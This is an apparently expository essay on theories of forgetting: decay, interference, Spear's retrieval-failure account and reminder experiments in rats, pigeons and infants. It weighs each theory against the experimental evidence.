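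Later research has not strengthened Penfield's argument. In 2017 Curot and colleagues reviewed 80 years of brain stimulation and found that less than 0.6% of stimulations produced anything like a memory. Most of these reports had little detail, and only one patient described what seemed to be a detailed memory of an event he said he had never thought about before. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (2023) considers whether such flashbacks are new mental constructions that patients mistake for memories. Even if a few are real, they show only that those particular memories had survived.

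The Loftuses' criticism does not apply to Tulving's experiments, because he knew which words people had learned and could mark each answer right or wrong. Penfield usually could not check whether the scenes his patients described had happened.

Elizabeth Loftus also studied a case in which the memory itself might change. A witness sees a hammer, later hears misleading information about a screwdriver, and then remembers a screwdriver. One view is that the new information alters the memory of the hammer. In 1985, Morton and colleagues argued that it only makes the original memory harder to reach, and McCloskey and Zaragoza argued that it does not impair the memory at all. As with *chair–dog* and *chair–tree*, a wrong answer does not show what happened to the original memory.

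### Storage strength and retrieval strength

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed in 1992 that every memory has two separate strengths. *Storage strength* is how well a person has learned something, and *retrieval strength* is how easily the person can recall it at the moment. A hotel guest's memory of the room number has high retrieval strength but low storage strength, so the guest will forget the number soon after leaving. Someone who can't recall the address of a childhood home may still have high storage strength for it, and would then relearn it very quickly.

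In the Bjorks' theory, only retrieval strength determines whether someone can recall a memory on a given occasion. Retrieval strength falls when the memory goes unused and when the person learns other things. Storage strength slows this fall and makes retrieval strength rise faster when the person studies the material again, which would explain the savings that Ebbinghaus measured. Studying or recalling something increases both strengths, but storage strength increases more when retrieval strength is low. It is therefore better to wait until a poem has become a little hard to recall before going over it again than to do so straight away.

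The Bjorks called this a new theory of disuse, after Thorndike's law, but in their version people who don't use a memory lose only their access to it. They assumed that storage strength never falls. The Loftuses' objection applies here, since no experiment has shown this to be true of all memories, but most of the theory doesn't depend on it. If storage strength fell slowly over many years, the theory would still hold over days and weeks.

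### Forgetting caused by recall

Recalling one thing can make it harder to recall another. In *Recall as a self-limiting process*, Roediger gave people the names of some of the categories in a word list. Compared with people given no names, they recalled more words from the named categories but fewer from the others. The more names he gave them, the worse they did on the remaining categories. An unrelated task that took the same amount of time did not have this effect.

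Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) found that practicing recall of some words in a category made the others harder to recall, an effect called *retrieval-induced forgetting*. People studied words from eight categories, including fruits. They then practiced recalling half of the words from four of the categories, using hints such as "Fruit Or" for "orange". On a test 20 minutes later, they recalled nearly three-quarters of the words they had practiced. They recalled a little under 40% of the other words from the same categories, such as "banana", compared with nearly 50% of the words from the categories they had not practiced.

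A simple explanation is response competition, in which "orange" comes to mind so readily after the practice that it blocks "banana". Anderson and the Bjorks favored *inhibition* instead. In their account, "banana" also comes to mind while a person is trying to recall "orange", and the person suppresses it. The suppression lasts until the test.

They had two reasons for this. First, recalling the practiced words at the start of the test might have got in the way of the others, but the forgetting remained when they prevented this. Second, the forgetting mainly affected common members of a category and had little effect on uncommon fruits, although weak memories should be the easiest to block. On the inhibition account, an uncommon fruit rarely comes to mind during practice, so there is no need to suppress it.

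Bekinschtein, Weisstaub and colleagues (2018), in *A retrieval-specific mechanism of adaptive forgetting in the mammalian brain*, looked for the same effect in rats. Rats like to explore new things, so a rat that spends more time on a new object than an old one shows that it remembers the old one. The team measured this preference as

*(time on new object − time on old object) / total time*,

which is zero if the rat shows no preference.

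Twelve rats explored object A and then object B in the same arena. Half an hour later, the team put each rat back in the arena three times with one of these objects, say A, and another object it had never seen there. The rats spent more time on the other object, so they apparently remembered A. When the team later tested them with B and a completely new object, they explored both equally, as if they had never seen B. The same rats remembered objects like B well if they had spent the time between learning and the test in their cages or exploring other objects in the arena.

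To test for blocking, the team ran another experiment in which the rats met one more object, J, after practicing A. If the strong memory of A were blocking other memories of the arena, it should have blocked J as well. The rats forgot B but remembered J. The forgetting disappeared when the team silenced the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps control behavior, with a drug.

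This is good evidence against simple blocking, but inhibition is not the only alternative. Some psychologists think retrieval practice changes a person's mental context, so things learned before the practice become harder to recall. That would also explain why the rats forgot B but not J, since they encountered J afterwards. Raaijmakers and Jakab argued in 2013 that competition, without inhibition, can explain the findings in people.

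The experiments also don't show whether rats that treated B as new had lost their memory of it or were only temporarily unable to retrieve it. Bekinschtein and his colleagues think that inhibition during practice triggers a lasting disruption of the memory, but they tested the rats only half an hour after practice ended.

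## Spear's retrieval-failure account, 1970 to 1978

Psychologists had studied forgetting in people since 1885, but in the early 1960s many of them still doubted that trained animals forget much. They thought an animal's habits were more or less permanent as long as its surroundings stayed the same and it learned nothing that conflicted with those habits. They often cited B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which retained a trained response for several years, but seldom mentioned that some of the losses reached 75%.

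Henry Gleitman of the University of Pennsylvania described eight years of his experiments on forgetting in a chapter of Honig and James's *Animal Memory* (1971). He pointed out that animals have an advantage over people in this kind of research. A student who learns a word list has already learned thousands of other things that might interfere with it, and will learn more before the test, whereas a rat can spend two months in a cage where very little happens.

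### Rats that forgot

In an experiment that Gleitman published with Steinman in 1963, 20 rats learned to run along a six-foot runway for a reward. They ran four times a day for five days. As a test, some made 12 more rewarded runs the next day, and the others did so after 64 days. Gleitman compared each rat's times on the test with those on its last four training runs. The rats that had waited 64 days had slowed down more, both on the first test run and over the next 11.

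To rule out simpler explanations, Gleitman kept the rats equally hungry throughout, housed them in the same cages and room, and handled them at the same time each day. He also trained the one-day rats about two months after the others, so that both groups were the same age when they took the test.

Interference theory does not easily explain this result, because the rats had no earlier training that conflicted with running down the runway and little chance to learn anything conflicting in their cages. Decay explains it easily. But Gleitman also found conditions under which rats do not forget, so a decay theorist has to add that some traces last much longer than others.

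Another possible cause is that the rats themselves changed, even though Gleitman could keep their surroundings constant. The one-day rats were practically the same age at the test as in training, while the 64-day rats were two months older. His rats were only 100 to 180 days old when an experiment began, so two months was a long time for them. If a rat's bodily condition was one of the cues for the memory, that cue had changed by the 64-day test.

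### Lapses and losses

Norman Spear, then at Rutgers University, thought that missing cues explained much of forgetting. He knew interference theory well. As his *Vita* (2014) records, he took his doctorate at Northwestern University in 1963 and published a paper with Ekstrand and Underwood a year later. He set out his view in three main works. The first was "Forgetting as retrieval failure", a chapter in the same book as Gleitman's. The second was *Retrieval of memory in animals* (1973), a long article in *Psychological Review*, and the third was *The Processing of Memories* (1978), a book of more than 500 pages about animals and people.

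In the 1971 chapter Spear distinguished *lapses* from *losses*, defining both by behavior. A lapse is poor performance before the animal has met the reward or punishment again. A loss is slower relearning after the rewards or punishments resume. A rat that runs slowly on its first trial after a month, finds food, and runs at full speed on every later trial has had a lapse but no loss. Relearning speed, like Ebbinghaus's savings, can reveal a memory that doesn't show in the first attempt at recall.

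*Retention of a running response following appetitive acquisition, extinction, and discrimination* (Ludvigson, McCleary and Boedeker, 1980) applied these measures to 60 rats that had run to food 30 times. Groups of 12 rats waited between one minute and 30 days. The rats that had waited 30 days were slower on the first run after the wait, both in the middle of the runway and at the end, so they had a lapse. They were also slower in the middle section over the next five runs, so they had a slight loss as well.

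Gleitman's rats also had a loss, since they were still slow after they had started finding rewards again. This is evidence that not all forgetting consists of lapses, but it doesn't prove that any trace had gone. If the rats' older bodies gave them the wrong cues for retrieving the memory on the first run, they would still do so on the fifth.

### A memory as a set of attributes

Spear described a memory as a collection of *attributes*, each representing one part of an experience. A child who teases a cat and gets scratched may store the pain, the cat's yowl, the mother's scream, the child's fright and whether it happened in the living room or on the patio. A rat that has to leave a compartment within five seconds to avoid a shock may store the shock and the grid floor. It may also store the odor of the room, the feel of the experimenter's hand, its own hunger or fear, and its hormonal state,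 which varies with the time of day.

People can forget some attributes of a memory and keep others. Spear once told a class about his daughter, who at two had named her dolls "Darfy" and "Lub-Lub". At five she did not recognize the names and thought her father rather odd for suggesting them. A former student later told Spear that he still remembered both names, but not why Spear had told the story.

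An animal can retrieve a memory only if enough of the right attributes are present at the test, either around the animal or inside it. In *Contextual stimuli and memory retrieval in pigeons*, Hickis, Robles and Thomas (1977) summarize Spear's theory as attributing much forgetting to cues that are unsuitable, too few, or both. Tulving and Thomson's principle of encoding specificity, published in the same year as Spear's article, is a similar idea about people and words.

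In a made-up example, a rat's memory of the shock compartment has six attributes: the grid floor, the odor of the room, the experimenter's touch, the shock, hunger and a mid-morning hormonal state. Any four of them are enough for retrieval. The next morning, every attribute except the shock is present, and the rat leaves the compartment at once. Three months later, a different person tests the hungry rat in another room in the evening. Only the grid floor and the hunger remain, and the rat behaves as if it had never learned the task. A brief shock would bring the count to three, which is still too few. A brief shock in the original room would bring it to four, because the odor would also be present, and the rat would retrieve the memory.

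Spear's account does not supply real numbers of this kind. It also allows for differences that an experimenter cannot see. Spear held that an animal stores its own responses to events, and that these responses depend on its internal state and earlier learning. The same box may therefore give a calm rat and a frightened rat different cues.

### What a delay does

In this account, a delay impairs retrieval for two reasons. First, cues change as the rat gets older, the seasons pass, and a new assistant takes over the feeding. Second, the animal goes on learning, and new memories that share attributes with the old one compete with it.

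Retrieval failure could also explain findings that other psychologists had used to support decay or interference. Ebbinghaus could have lost savings over a month because his circumstances and state of mind had changed since he learned the syllables. To explain why he forgot fastest in the first hour, a retrieval theorist would need another assumption, perhaps that a learner's internal state changes most during that hour. Jenkins and Dallenbach's students could have remembered more after sleeping because they had formed fewer new memories that shared cues with the lists.

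Spear had already studied proactive interference in this way with David Chiszar. In their 1969 experiment, which Hickis and colleagues describe, rats learned to choose between the arms of a T-shaped maze by their brightness. All the rats then learned the opposite rule in one maze. Some had learned the original rule there, and others had learned it in a different maze in another room. The rats that had learned both rules in the same place made more errors and took longer to learn the second. Apparently the familiar room reminded them of the old rule, which interfered with learning the new one, and the change of room reduced this interference for the other rats.

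The three accounts make different predictions about what should happen when an experimenter changes the conditions.

| Conditions | Decay | Interference | Retrieval failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder too weak to teach the task by itself | Some help at most, because part of the trace has gone | Little help if other learning erased the memory, more if it only competes | Much of the memory returns |
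| A test in new surroundings | No effect | No direct effect, but less competition from memories tied to the old place | Worse memory for what the animal learned in the old place |
| A long wait in which nothing else changes | Forgetting | No forgetting | No forgetting |
| A wait after which the original conditions return | No recovery | Recovery, if the competition has faded | Recovery |

The best way to separate decay from the other two would be a long wait in which nothing else changes, but nobody can arrange one for a living animal. It is easier to show that a memory can last. *Proust and involuntary retrieval* describes chimpanzees and orangutans that had once used hidden tools to get a reward. Several years later, the apes remembered exactly where the tool was when researchers gave them a specific cue from the original event. Some memories can evidently last for years, but this does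 not show that most do.

### The Kamin effect

In 1957 Leon Kamin found that memory can get worse and then better again, whereas it should get steadily worse if traces simply decay. He trained rats to avoid a shock and tested them after different delays. According to *Clocking In Time to Gate Memory Processes*, they did well after one minute and worst after an hour. After 6 and 24 hours they did about as well as after one minute. Psychologists call this dip the *Kamin effect*.

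Kamin suggested that rats have two memory systems. One is strong right after training and then fades, while the other builds up slowly. After an hour, the first has faded and the second has not yet built up.

Spear explained the dip as a retrieval failure caused by changes in the rat's internal state. Shocks are stressful, and stress sets off changes in the body that continue for hours. A few minutes after training, the rat is still in much the same state as when it learned the task. An hour or more later, its state has changed, so it lacks some of the internal cues that were present during learning. A day later, its state again resembles the one in which training began.

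Another possible explanation was that the rats still remembered the task after an hour but were too sluggish or too frightened to perform it. In 1970 Stephen Klein and Spear tested memory in a way that made this explanation less likely. Their rats learned to avoid a shock and then, after 5 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours or 24 hours, had to learn a task that conflicted with the first. A rat that remembers to run out of a compartment, for example, should have difficulty learning to stay inside, so a rat with a poor memory of the first task should learn the second one faster.

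When rats learned a conflicting second task 5 minutes or 24 hours after the first, the first task interfered with the second. After 1 or 4 hours it interfered much less, and the rats learned the second task as if they remembered little of the first. Generally poor condition does not easily explain this, because it should make any new task harder to learn. The argument is strongest when the second task requires a rat to move, because a rat frozen with fear might quickly learn to stay put.

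The rats' good memory after 24 hours, without further training in the first task, also shows that they had not lost the information at 1 or 4 hours. This fits Kamin's theory as well as Spear's, since in Kamin's theory the second memory was already present at those times and still building up. A reminder during the dip could help to separate the two theories, because it should bring the memory back if the rat lacks only the right cues, but do little if neither memory system is working.

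Later experiments gave mixed support to the retrieval explanation. Barrett, Leith and Ray reported in 1971 that the dip affected how quickly rats responded in a Y-shaped maze but not which arm they chose, and concluded that the dip had nothing to do with memory. In 1976, however, Bryan and Spear found a dip in rats' choices in a T-shaped maze. Holloway and Wansley found in 1973 that memory for a shock dipped repeatedly, at regular intervals. Repeated dips are hard to explain with one fading memory and one growing one, and make more sense if some internal state changes with the time of day.

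If the effect came only from the stress of shocks, it should not occur when rats work for food. Ludvigson and colleagues tested this. In one experiment, 50 rats learned to run to food. They then learned that a bright light meant food at the end of the runway, while darkness and a strip of coarse sandpaper meant none. A rat that remembered this left the start box quickly in the light and slowly in the dark. Rats did so one minute, 3 hours and 24 hours after training, but after 45 or 75 minutes they left at about the same speed in light and dark. A second experiment, with 42 rats, showed a similar dip after an hour.

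These rats erred by running too eagerly when there was no food, so sluggishness cannot have been the cause. Ludvigson and colleagues proposed that finding no food frustrates the rat, and that this internal state becomes part of the memory. When the frustration wears off, the rat loses a cue that would have held it back. The dip was clearest at the start of the runway, perhaps because the runway soon supplied enough other cues.

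### Pigeons with two sets of rules

Hickis and colleagues tested Spear's 1973 theory using an effect called *peak shift*. Suppose a pigeon gets grain for pecking at a yellow-green light with a wavelength of 555 nanometers, but nothing for pecking at a slightly yellower light of 576. If an experimenter then shows it a range of colors, it usually pecks most at a light greener than 555, such as 538, which is further from the unrewarded color. This shows that the pigeon's response to the rewarded color depends on what it has learned about the unrewarded one.

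In his 1972 doctoral dissertation, Miller had used peak shifts to find out which of two conflicting rules a pigeon was following. His birds first learned that 576 was good and 555 was bad, in a dark box with a hissing noise. They then learned the opposite rule with a lamp on and a tone playing. When Miller tested birds with the lamp and the tone, they pecked most at 549, as expected under the new rule. When he tested others in the dark with the noise, they pecked most at 587, as expected under the old rule. Learning the new rule had evidently not erased the old one, although a bird tested only with the lamp and the tone would have seemed to have forgotten it.

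Hickis and colleagues asked whether different backgrounds could also keep two memories from mixing. Their pigeons learned two problems on alternate days:

- On odd days, pecking at the 555 light brought grain and pecking at a line tilted to 75 degrees did not.
- On even days, pecking at a vertical line brought grain and pecking at the 576 light did not.

On any one day, the bird only had to tell a color from a line, and that kind of training does not normally produce a peak shift. But a bird that combined the two days would know that one color was good and a similar color was bad, and likewise for the lines, so its peak should shift.

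Six birds learned both problems in the dark with noise. Another six had the dark and noise on odd days, and the lamp and a tone on even days. If background cues separate memories, the second group should retrieve only one day's problem at the test and show no peak shift. A third group of six had both backgrounds in random order, to check that variety alone did not remove the peak shift. Each bird trained until at least 85% of its pecks in two consecutive sessions were at the rewarded stimulus. Half the birds in each group then took a test with five colors, and the other half took one with five lines.

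| Background | Average days to learn | Birds with a peak shift | Birds that pecked least at the unrewarded color or line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both problems | 44 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| A different one for each problem | about 20 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Two backgrounds in random order | 50 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The results were as Spear's theory predicted. Birds with a separate background for each problem also learned in less than half the time, presumably because they did not confuse one day's rule with the other's.

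There were only 18 birds, and uneven learning weakens the result a little. The three birds in the other groups that showed no peak shift had all learned the other day's problem less well. Two of the six birds with separate backgrounds had also learned it less well, so they might not have shown a shift anyway. That leaves four birds that had learned both problems well and still showed no shift. However, all 12 birds in the other groups pecked least at the unrewarded stimulus, and none of the six with separate backgrounds did.

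Hickis and colleagues also described a rival explanation that does not involve retrieval. In theories of conditioning such as Rescorla and Wagner's, an animal learns about everything present during training as one combined stimulus. A pigeon trained in the dark with noise learns to peck at "555 light plus darkness plus noise". When it meets part of that combination again, it behaves as it would toward the whole. The lamp and the tone belong to a different combination, so what the bird learned about the 576 light has no effect. This account explains the pigeon results as well as Spear's theory does, and it also explains the results of Miller and of Chiszar and Spear. In all three experiments, the background was still present while the experimenters measured the animals' responses.

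The two explanations predict different behavior after the background is removed. Hickis and colleagues proposed showing a bird one of the backgrounds briefly and then testing it without that background. If the background retrieves a memory, the bird should keep behaving as if that day's rule applied. If the background is just part of the stimulus, seeing it briefly beforehand should make no difference. They were running this experiment when they published.

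### Can anyone refute it?

When a memory fails to return, Spear's defenders can always say that the right cue hasn't been tried. But his account also predicts which conditions should help or harm retrieval, and those predictions can fail. If the pigeons with two backgrounds had shown peak shifts, for example, that would have been evidence against the theory.

The theory's defenders can explain away a failed prediction by pointing to some internal state that nobody measured. Ludvigson and colleagues came close to this. In their first experiment, rats learned to run for food and then stopped finding any. Memory for the unrewarded runs, judged by how slowly the rats set off, was good after a minute, poor after an hour, good after three hours and poor again after a day. When their laboratory repeated the experiment almost exactly, memory simply declined. They suggested that both results might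 be genuine, because small differences in how the rats waited at the start could have hidden the dip the second time. They also needed extra assumptions to explain why the rats' memory for the food itself showed no such dip, and why memory recovered after three hours. Each assumption is reasonable, but with enough of them the theory could fit almost any pattern. A more convincing test would be to predict the result in advance and then change the internal state with a drug or a hormone.

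Gleitman's runway experiment presents a similar problem. He held nearly everything constant and the rats still forgot, which seems to be what decay predicts and retrieval failure does not. A defender of Spear can answer that the rats had aged. In 1993 Mark Bouton went further and proposed, in *Context, time, and memory retrieval in the interference paradigms of Pavlovian learning*, that time is itself a context. He used this idea to explain several kinds of interference together, including why they change with time. But if the passage of time always counts as a change of context, forgetting over a long, uneventful wait can never be evidence against the theory.

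A more specific objection is that animals also forget the details of the place where they learned something. Riccio, Richardson and Ebner first raised this problem in 1984 and returned to it in *The Contextual Change Paradox Is Still Unresolved* (1999). Spear's account attributes ordinary forgetting to small, unplanned changes in the surroundings between training and test. But a rat that would notice a different room the day after training may treat the two rooms as the same a few weeks later. Changes of context should therefore matter less as time passes, yet they would have to matter more for Spear's account to explain forgetting. Bouton, Nelson and Rosas had tried to resolve the paradox, but Riccio and colleagues were not persuaded. The objection is weaker when the changes are large, and weaker against the other half of Spear's explanation, that animals acquire competing memories.

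Spear was fairly cautious about permanence. In *The Processing of Memories* he called stored memories "relatively permanent", then proposed, as a useful working assumption, that they are ordinarily "absolutely permanent once stored". His distinction between lapses and losses also allows for memories that do not come back. Some of the evidence in his opening chapter is weak, such as a report that adults who shout "No, I won't!" at a group of people may suddenly recall events from childhood. Like the reports of Penfield's patients, such recollections are hard to check.

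He began the book with a case that is awkward for his account, the blackouts some people have after drinking heavily. In the milder kind, a person cannot remember part of the evening, but the memory may return when someone mentions what happened. In the severe kind, hours or even days are missing, and intense prompting often brings nothing back. Spear wrote that nobody understood the cause. The memories might have been out of reach or gone, or alcohol might have kept the brain from storing them, which would not count as forgetting.

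## Recovery or relearning: reminder experiments and their critics, 1966 to 2004

If animals forget because cues are missing, an experimenter should be able to bring a memory back by supplying a few of them. Researchers tried this with rats and babies that had forgotten something learned early in life, and with animals that had lost a memory after a shock or injury to the brain. Many of the memories seemed to come back, but it was hard to show that the reminder had not simply taught the task again.

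### Memories from infancy

Adults remember almost nothing from their first two or three years, which psychologists call *infantile amnesia*. Rats forget their early lives too, although some explanations depend on abilities that only people have, such as storing events in words, which a child who can't talk yet can't do. Campbell, Jaynes and Misanin (1968), in *Retention of A Light-dark Discrimination in Rats of Different Ages*, trained 140 young rats and 131 adults to press a lever for food and to distinguish light from dark, until both ages performed equally well. Different groups then took a test immediately or after 1, 38, 75 or 150 days. The rats trained young remembered less, both about the light and about pressing the lever.

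Since the young rats had learned the task as well as the adults, poor learning can't explain the difference. A developing brain rewires itself and could destroy old traces, which would be a storage loss. But a grown rat also has a larger body, sharper senses and different hormones, so on Spear's account it may lack many of the cues it would need to retrieve an early memory. Infantile amnesia therefore became a test case, because if reminders could bring early memories back, growth had not erased them.

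Campbell and Jaynes (1966), in *Reinstatement*, had already shown that early memories can last if occasional reminders maintain them. They gave newly weaned rats a series of shocks in one of two connected compartments. Some of these rats then received a single shock there each week for three weeks, while others received no more shocks. A third group received only the weekly shocks. Four weeks after training, the rats that had received both the training and the weekly shocks avoided the compartment far more than either other group.

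Neither the training nor the weekly shocks were enough alone, but this does not show that a forgotten memory came back. The first weekly shock came after seven days, when the rats may still have remembered a good deal, and each shock could have strengthened a fading trace. Campbell and Jaynes defined *reinstatement* as partial repetition of an experience that maintains its effects over time, and did not claim that a forgotten memory had returned.

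A later experiment is even easier to explain as relearning, because some of its rats got an hour of practice every week, which is more than a reminder. Campbell and Jaynes (1969), in *Effect of Duration of Reinstatement on Retention of A Visual Discrimination*, trained 160 young rats to distinguish light from dark, then gave them one session a week for ten weeks. The sessions lasted 0, 7.5, 15, 30 or 60 minutes, and the rats with longer sessions remembered the task better.

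In Spear's reminder treatments, by contrast, the experimenter waited until the animal had forgotten, then gave it one reminder shortly before the test. Adler, Wilk and Rovee-Collier (2000), in *Reinstatement versus Reactivation Effects on Active Memory in Infants*, complain that most developmental psychologists do not distinguish the two procedures. The difference matters because only a reminder given after forgetting can show that a lost memory has returned.

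Carolyn Rovee-Collier, a psychologist at Rutgers University, gave such reminders to babies. She tied one end of a ribbon to a baby's ankle and the other to a mobile above the crib, so that the mobile moved when the baby kicked. She then tested the babies' memory with the ribbon disconnected (Rovee-Collier, 1999, *The Development of Infant Memory*). Babies who recognized the mobile kicked more than they had before training. Because kicking no longer moved the mobile, they could not relearn the task during the test.

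Three-month-olds normally forget the task in about a week. In an experiment that Rovee-Collier and her colleagues published in 1980, some babies saw the mobile moving for three minutes on the day before the test. An experimenter moved it, so the babies' own kicks had no effect. These babies showed no forgetting two or even four weeks after training. Untrained babies who saw the same reminder did not kick more than usual.

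The reminder never showed the babies that kicking moves the mobile, so they must have kept that knowledge from training. The reminder might still have strengthened a weak memory of the mobile itself. A month's retention shows that a baby who seems to have forgotten something may still have it in memory, but it does not explain why adults remember nothing from infancy.

### Amnesia after electroconvulsive shock

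Researchers can also induce forgetting in animals. In a typical experiment, a rat steps from a bright compartment into a dark one and receives a shock to its feet. The next day it stays out of the dark compartment. But if the experimenter follows the foot shock immediately with a current through the brain strong enough to cause a convulsion, the rat walks in the next day as if it had never received the foot shock. The same current has little effect if it comes many hours after training.

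Most researchers concluded that the current had interrupted consolidation, the process that makes a new trace stable, and that the rat forgot because it never finished storing the memory. But in several experiments from the late 1960s and early 1970s, rats began avoiding the compartment again after a reminder, a foot shock given in a different place. That shock could not have taught them directly which compartment to avoid.

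Ralph Miller and Alan Springer argued from these recoveries that the convulsion leaves the memory in storage but makes it hard to retrieve. In *Implications of recovery from experimental amnesia* (1974), they compared this explanation with relearning and found retrieval failure more plausible. They also pointed out that both explanations require some information to survive the convulsion, so the brain must be able to store it within seconds or less. Miller was still arguing this decades later, when he and Matzel put the time at milliseconds.

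Another result challenged the idea that a convulsion only interrupts the storage of new memories. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes an experiment in which electroconvulsive shock did not affect a rat's day-old fear memory. But if the rat briefly encountered the cue for that memory just before the convulsion, it later lost its fear, even though the memory was just as old. Perhaps retrieving a memory makes its trace fragile, so that it must be stabilized again, a process called *reconsolidation*. Or perhaps the active memory becomes linked to the unusual internal state caused by the convulsion, and the rat later has trouble retrieving the memory without that state.

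In some experiments, memory also recovered without a separate reminder when rats took the same test several times. Schneider, Tyler and Jinich (1974), in *Recovery From Retrograde Amnesia*, suspected that the rats were relearning during the tests. A rat that still felt some fear in the apparatus could learn, during one test, to connect that fear with entering the compartment. They removed this opportunity by preventing the response, changing the cues in the apparatus, or confining the rat there until its fear had faded. None of these rats recovered the memory. This is good evidence that repeated testing can cause relearning, but it doesn't show what happens after a single shock in another box. Changing the apparatus also removes retrieval cues, so on Spear's account it should prevent recovery as well.

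### A weak trace plus a little learning

In 1973, Paul Gold and his colleagues made the most important objection to the reminder experiments. They argued that a convulsion might destroy most of a memory and leave a remnant too weak to affect behavior. A foot shock could then strengthen the remnant enough for the rat to avoid the compartment again.

Suppose a rat stays out of the dark compartment only if its memory has a strength of at least 10. Training gives it a strength of 12, the convulsion cuts this to 7, and the rat walks in. A reminder adds 4, for a total of 11, and the rat stays out. An untrained rat given the same reminder goes from 0 to 4 and walks in. So a reminder too weak to change an untrained rat's behavior can keep the trained rat out by adding new learning, even though the 5 points lost to the convulsion never return.

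The usual control therefore doesn't answer the objection, because untrained animals have no weak trace to build on. Gold's group made a better comparison, with rats that had received only weak training and no convulsion. A separate foot shock improved their performance too. If the shock could strengthen a poorly learned memory, it might do the same for a damaged one.

A foot shock might also make a rat more fearful in general, so that it would hesitate to enter any dark compartment, even if it remembered nothing about this one. The test was poorly suited to distinguishing general fear from a precise memory, because either may keep a rat where it is.

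Some researchers tried reminders that carried no information about the task. Several groups gave rats hormones such as adrenaline before the test. In 1975, Hinderliter, Webster and Riccio caused amnesia in rats by chilling them after training, and found that chilling them again before the test could bring the memory back. Chilling doesn't teach a rat that a compartment is dangerous, but the result makes sense if the rat had stored the memory together with its unusual bodily state and could retrieve it when that state returned.

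These experiments are much harder to explain as relearning, though they do not show that the whole trace survived. In the example above, a hormone that made the rat more alert might lower the strength needed for retrieval from 10 to 6, so the damaged memory, with a strength of 7, would be enough. The rat would regain access to its memory even though part of that memory was still lost.

In 2006 the journal *Learning & Memory* devoted a special section to whether such amnesia is a loss of memory or a failure of retrieval. Its introduction, *Unraveling the impenetrable nature of amnesia* (2006), reprints a letter to contributors saying that nobody had ever completely resolved the question. A review by Alfei, Miller, Ryan and Urcelay, *Rethinking Memory Impairments* (2025), takes a strong position for retrieval failure, arguing that suitable cues can restore most if not all of these memories,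 and that treatments thought to erase a memory instead produce new learning that interferes with it. The recoveries are better evidence that cues can restore most of these memories than that they can restore all of them.

### A reminder that pointed to the wrong place

A reminder with false information offers a sharper test. The animal should learn the false information if the reminder works by teaching, but go back to what it originally knew if the reminder works by helping retrieval. Livia de Hoz, Stephen Martin and Richard Morris used this test in *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering* (2004).

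They trained 73 rats in a circular pool two meters across. Cloudy water hid a platform fixed just below the surface. Each rat had 40 trials over four days, starting from different points on the edge, so it had to learn where the platform was from landmarks around the room. All but four learned to reach it within 15 seconds on average.

A day or two later the team operated on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that rats need for this kind of memory. They destroyed nearly all of it in some rats and about two-thirds in others. A third group had *sham surgery*, which left the hippocampus intact. After excluding rats whose injuries were the wrong size, the team had 19 rats with complete damage, 18 with partial damage and 22 with sham surgery.

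Two weeks after training, each rat swam for 60 seconds with no platform available, while the team measured where it searched. The platform then rose, either in its old place or in the opposite quarter of the pool. The rat climbed on and stayed for 30 seconds. An hour later it took the same test again.

| Damage to the hippocampus | First test | Second test, after finding the platform in its old place | Second test, after finding it in the opposite place |
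|---|---|---|---|
| None (sham surgery) | Searched in the old place | Searched there even more | Shifted toward the opposite place |
| Partial | No preference | Preferred the old place | Preferred the old place |
| Complete | No preference | No preference | No preference |

The rats with partial damage seemed to have forgotten the location, but climbing onto a platform anywhere in the pool reminded them of it. Even those that had just found the platform on the wrong side went back to searching the side where they had trained. Relearning would have led them to search the wrong side, as it did the healthy rats. General fear or alertness can't explain their behavior either, because it would not lead them to search a particular part of the pool.

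The next day the team moved all the rats to a different pool to check whether they could learn a location from a single visit. The rats had two tests an hour apart, and the platform appeared at the end of the first. Only the rats with sham surgery searched in the right area on the second test. The rats with partial damage had recovered their old memory after one reminder, but they learned nothing measurable about the new pool from the same experience.

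This answers Gold's objection better than the earlier experiments did, but not completely. The reminder might have taught the rats something general about escaping from water, which helped them use a weak memory of the location. De Hoz and colleagues thought this unlikely because the damaged rats still had these general skills. They already swam at the right distance from the wall and climbed readily onto the platform. Every rat also found a platform after the first test, so the experiment can't show whether the swim alone would have reminded them.

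Damage to the hippocampus may well have destroyed part of the trace too, so the team attributed the first failure to retrieval only "at least in part". The results from the rats with complete damage are harder to interpret. These rats might have lost the memory itself, or it might have survived elsewhere in the brain without a hippocampus to retrieve it. De Hoz and colleagues describe monkeys that could no longer tell apart pictures they had learned about before an injury to the hippocampus. After receiving grafts of new hippocampal cells, the monkeys regained one of these memories, which the new cells could not have contained.

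### Extinction, place and time

Animals also stop showing a memory when circumstances change. A rat that repeatedly hears a tone followed by a shock learns to freeze at the tone. If the tone then sounds repeatedly without the shock, the rat gradually stops freezing. This is extinction, which Barnes and Underwood had compared to forgetting a list of words.

In the best-known model of conditioning, by Rescorla and Wagner, extinction is unlearning. Let *V* be the strength of the link between tone and shock. For a single tone, each trial changes it by

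*ΔV = k × (λ − V)*,

where *k* is the speed of learning and *λ* is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it does not. With *k* = 0.2, a link with a strength of 0.9 drops to about 0.1 after ten tones without a shock. The model has no place where the old 0.9 could survive.

But the fear can come back after a wait, which is called spontaneous recovery, or after the rat is shocked again without the tone. And if the rat learned its fear in one box and lost it in another, it freezes at the tone again when it goes back to the first box, an effect called *renewal*. Gold's objection hardly applies to spontaneous recovery or renewal, because the rat receives no new shock that could strengthen a weak trace. Extinction might still erase part of the link, since the fear that returns after a wait is usually weaker than the original.

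Bouton attributed all of this to retrieval. In *Context, time, and memory retrieval in the interference paradigms of Pavlovian learning*, he argued that the rat keeps both memories, one in which the tone means shock and one in which it means nothing, and that its behavior depends on which it retrieves. He also proposed that some memories depend on context more than others. Moving a rat to a new box after it has learned to fear a tone often does not detectably change its fear, whereas moving it after extinction often brings the fear back. The first result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Spear's theory, in which a new place should make any memory harder to retrieve.

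If time is part of the context, spontaneous recovery is to be expected. A month after extinction, the rat is no longer in the context where it learned that the tone was harmless, even if it is in the same box. But "context" can mean almost anything, which weakens this explanation. *The computational nature of memory modification* criticizes retrieval theories for not specifying what a context consists of or when a new one begins.

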